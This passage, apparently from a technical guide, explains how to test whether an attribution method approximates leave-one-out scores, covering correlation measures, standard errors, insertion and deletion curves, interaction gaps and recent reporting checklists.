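If leave-one-out is the chosen reference, a test of a method that claims to approximate it with less compute should first fix the output, the removal rule and the feature size, then use them for the leave-one-out scores and all the curves. Common evaluation settings often don't meet this condition. Møller and colleagues, for instance, set removed pixels to zero for deletion but start from a blurred image for insertion. This is a normal way to compare attribution methods, but no single set of leave-one-out scores uses the same removal rule as both curves.

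The approximation may have its own baseline, such as the black image that integrated gradients often starts from. If possible, we should set this baseline to match the removal rule. Otherwise a poor result may only show that the two methods compare the input with different baselines.

Next, we choose a sample of inputs and compute exact leave-one-out scores for all their features. This is practical for short inputs. For 200 texts of 100 tokens each, it takes 200 × 101 = 20,200 runs of the model.

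For very long inputs, we can score a random sample of features, as long as we choose them before looking at the attribution. *LoRIF* (2026) does this for training-data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features, so leave-one-out means retraining the model without one example. *LoRIF* picked 50 of 1,024 training examples at random before computing any attribution, then trained 2,550 models, using 50 random seeds, to measure the examples' effects. Testing only the examples that its method ranked highest could have missed influential examples that the method ranked low.

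A random sample can miss the important features when there are few of them. If 5 tokens in a text of 2,000 have large effects, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 12% chance of including any of them. Without them, the correlation would mostly describe tokens that hardly affect the output. It is better to include some shorter inputs where we can score every token.

### What to report about agreement

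For each input, we should compute the Pearson correlation, a rank correlation and the top-k overlap between the method's scores and the leave-one-out scores. These three measures can differ greatly, as the five-feature example with attributions A and B showed. The correlations should use the signed, unnormalised scores. To test a claim that the scores are equal, we also need the average absolute difference.

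Each average should be reported with two measures of spread. The standard deviation over inputs shows how much the method's quality varies from one input to the next, and the standard error shows how precisely we know the average. With 200 inputs and a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.02. A user could then know the average precisely but still get a poor approximation on a particular text.

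*RL-IF* (2026) shows why the standard error matters. It tests three training-data attribution methods on a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, by comparing them with leave-one-out effects estimated from 256 retraining runs.

| Method | Average Pearson correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| RL-IF-full | 0.687 | 0.041 |
| TracIn | 0.538 | 0.165 |
| RL-IF-opt | 0.461 | 0.161 |

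RL-IF-full has the highest average, but its lead over TracIn is 0.149, which is smaller than TracIn's standard error. We can't be confident from these numbers alone that RL-IF-full approximates leave-one-out better. If both methods ran on the same random seeds, the average per-seed difference and its standard error would be a better test.

We should also report how many inputs, such as the film review, have an undefined correlation because their leave-one-out scores are all equal. Dropping these inputs without saying so would hide the cases where leave-one-out is least informative.

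### Curves and the sum of the scores

Insertion and deletion curves can't establish that a method approximates leave-one-out, but they help explain a low correlation. We should draw them for the method, for leave-one-out, for the average of several random orders, and for an order found by search. The random curve shows what a useless attribution would get, and the searched curve shows roughly how much room for improvement there is. Leave-one-out's curve can't serve as the upper limit, because other orders often score better.

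The search takes the most computation. Greedy deletion needs 5,050 runs for a text of 100 tokens, 50 times as many as leave-one-out, so it may be practical only for some of the texts. Searching is much faster on short inputs. On sentences that averaged 19 words, Zhou and Shah's search took 0.38 seconds with a beam size of 1 and 4.37 seconds with a beam size of 100, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

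With one more run, on the empty input, we can also compare the sum of the leave-one-out scores with v(N) − v(∅). The sum counts each interaction term m(T) once for every feature in T, while v(N) − v(∅) counts it once. The gap between them is therefore

Σ LOO(i) − (v(N) − v(∅)) = Σ (|T| − 1) m(T), over all non-empty T.

The terms for single features drop out because |T| − 1 is zero for them. A gap therefore proves that features interact.

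| Model | Sum of leave-one-out scores | v(N) − v(∅) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant features a and b, plus c | 0.3 | 1.3 | −1 |
| Product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4) | 72 | 24 | 48 |
| Film review | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| x₁x₂ − x₃x₄, every feature 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that equality doesn't rule out interaction, because positive and negative interaction terms can cancel. Removing random pairs of features can reveal these interactions. In the last row's model, removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 1, but their leave-one-out scores add up to 2.

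A gap also doesn't prove that leave-one-out gives a bad order. In the earlier example of a probability computed from three additive contributions, the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.137, while the probability rises by 0.729 from the empty input to the full one. Sorting by leave-one-out is still optimal for both curves.

### Reading the results

The table assumes that the method and leave-one-out share a removal rule and a feature size.

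| Agreement with leave-one-out | The method's curves | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High on every measure | Close to leave-one-out's | The method approximates leave-one-out on inputs like these |
| High Pearson and top-k, low rank correlation | Close to leave-one-out's | It finds the large scores but not the order of the small ones |
| High rank correlation, low Pearson | Close to leave-one-out's | It can replace leave-one-out for ranking, but not for predicting the size of a change |
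| Low on every measure | Close to leave-one-out's | It is not an approximation, and the curves failed to reveal this |
| Low on every measure | Better than leave-one-out's | The features interact, and the method may be more useful for removing several at once |
| Low on every measure | Close to random | There is little reason to use it for either purpose |

If the method and leave-one-out have equally good curves but the correlations are low, it helps to compare the curves for the random and searched orders. If the searched order barely beats the random one, as with the product x₁x₂x₃, the test can't separate good attributions from bad ones. If the searched order does much better than leave-one-out, very different rankings can have the same area under the curve as leave-one-out.

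A method can also correlate highly with leave-one-out and still produce clearly different insertion and deletion curves. If only one leave-one-out score is large, a method can get a high Pearson correlation by matching that score, even if it orders the other features differently. Some of those features may be redundant and have a large effect only when we remove several of them, so their order can change the area under the curve much more than their leave-one-out scores suggest.

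You et al. report a low Pearson correlation for AttnLRP on SST but don't report a rank correlation, so their result could belong in the third or fourth row.

### Recent proposals for reporting

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies in July 2026. It covers most of what we need to settle before a comparison, including the exact output, the feature size, the baseline, the meaning of a missing feature, and whether the study normalised the scores or took absolute values. It also includes random seeds and uncertainty estimates for methods that use sampling.

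The checklist is less helpful for testing an approximation. Its item on evidence requires at least one measure of faithfulness, such as the deletion or insertion area, and one of stability, which is how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly. A method could meet both requirements without anyone comparing it with leave-one-out. One of the checklist's model answers, for integrated gradients on an image classifier, gives an insertion area of 0.74 as the faithfulness result but no area for a random order or any other method, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

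Sarpong and Commey give a separate procedure for investigating why two methods disagree. They check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare the methods' baselines and rules for missing features, and measure each method's error against the same method run with more computation. They treat the disagreement as real only after these checks. The same order makes sense when a method correlates poorly with leave-one-out, since a wrong baseline is easier to fix than a wrong method.

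Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, published in October, separate the kinds of agreement more carefully. Their method scores how important each feature is across a whole dataset, and they want to know whether a smaller sample of the data gives the same result. They report three measures of disagreement between the two attributions:

- Rank disagreement is (1 − τ)/2, using the version of Kendall's τ that corrects for ties. Without ties, it is the share of pairs in the wrong order.
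- Top-k disagreement is 1 minus the number of features in both top-k lists, divided by the number in at least one of them.
- Curve disagreement is the largest gap between the two deletion curves or the two insertion curves at any point.

The smaller sample passes only if the three measures, and a fourth that compares the model's outputs on the two samples, are all below limits chosen in advance. This prevents researchers from deciding afterwards that whatever they found was close enough. Using the largest gap between the curves is stricter than comparing the areas under them, because two curves that cross can have the same area.

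In a separate experiment, the paper compares its method with leave-one-covariate-out, which measures how much a model's predictive performance across a dataset changes when the model lacks a feature. The paper treats the two methods as measuring different things, not as approximations of each other.

The table shows the paper's three measures of disagreement for attributions A and B from the five-feature example. The last row adds the Pearson correlation.

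| Comparison with leave-one-out | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank disagreement | 0 | 0.60 |
| Top-2 disagreement | 0 | 0.67 |
| Largest gap between curves, as a share of the full output | 0 | 3% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.73 | 0.999 |

With a limit of 5% on the curves, B would pass the curve check and fail the other two, and a single combined score might hide those failures. A would pass all three perfectly even though its scores have the wrong spacing. Sengupta and colleagues mainly want to preserve a ranking, so the spacing may not matter to them. Testing a claim to approximate leave-one-out scores also requires the Pearson correlation and the absolute difference.
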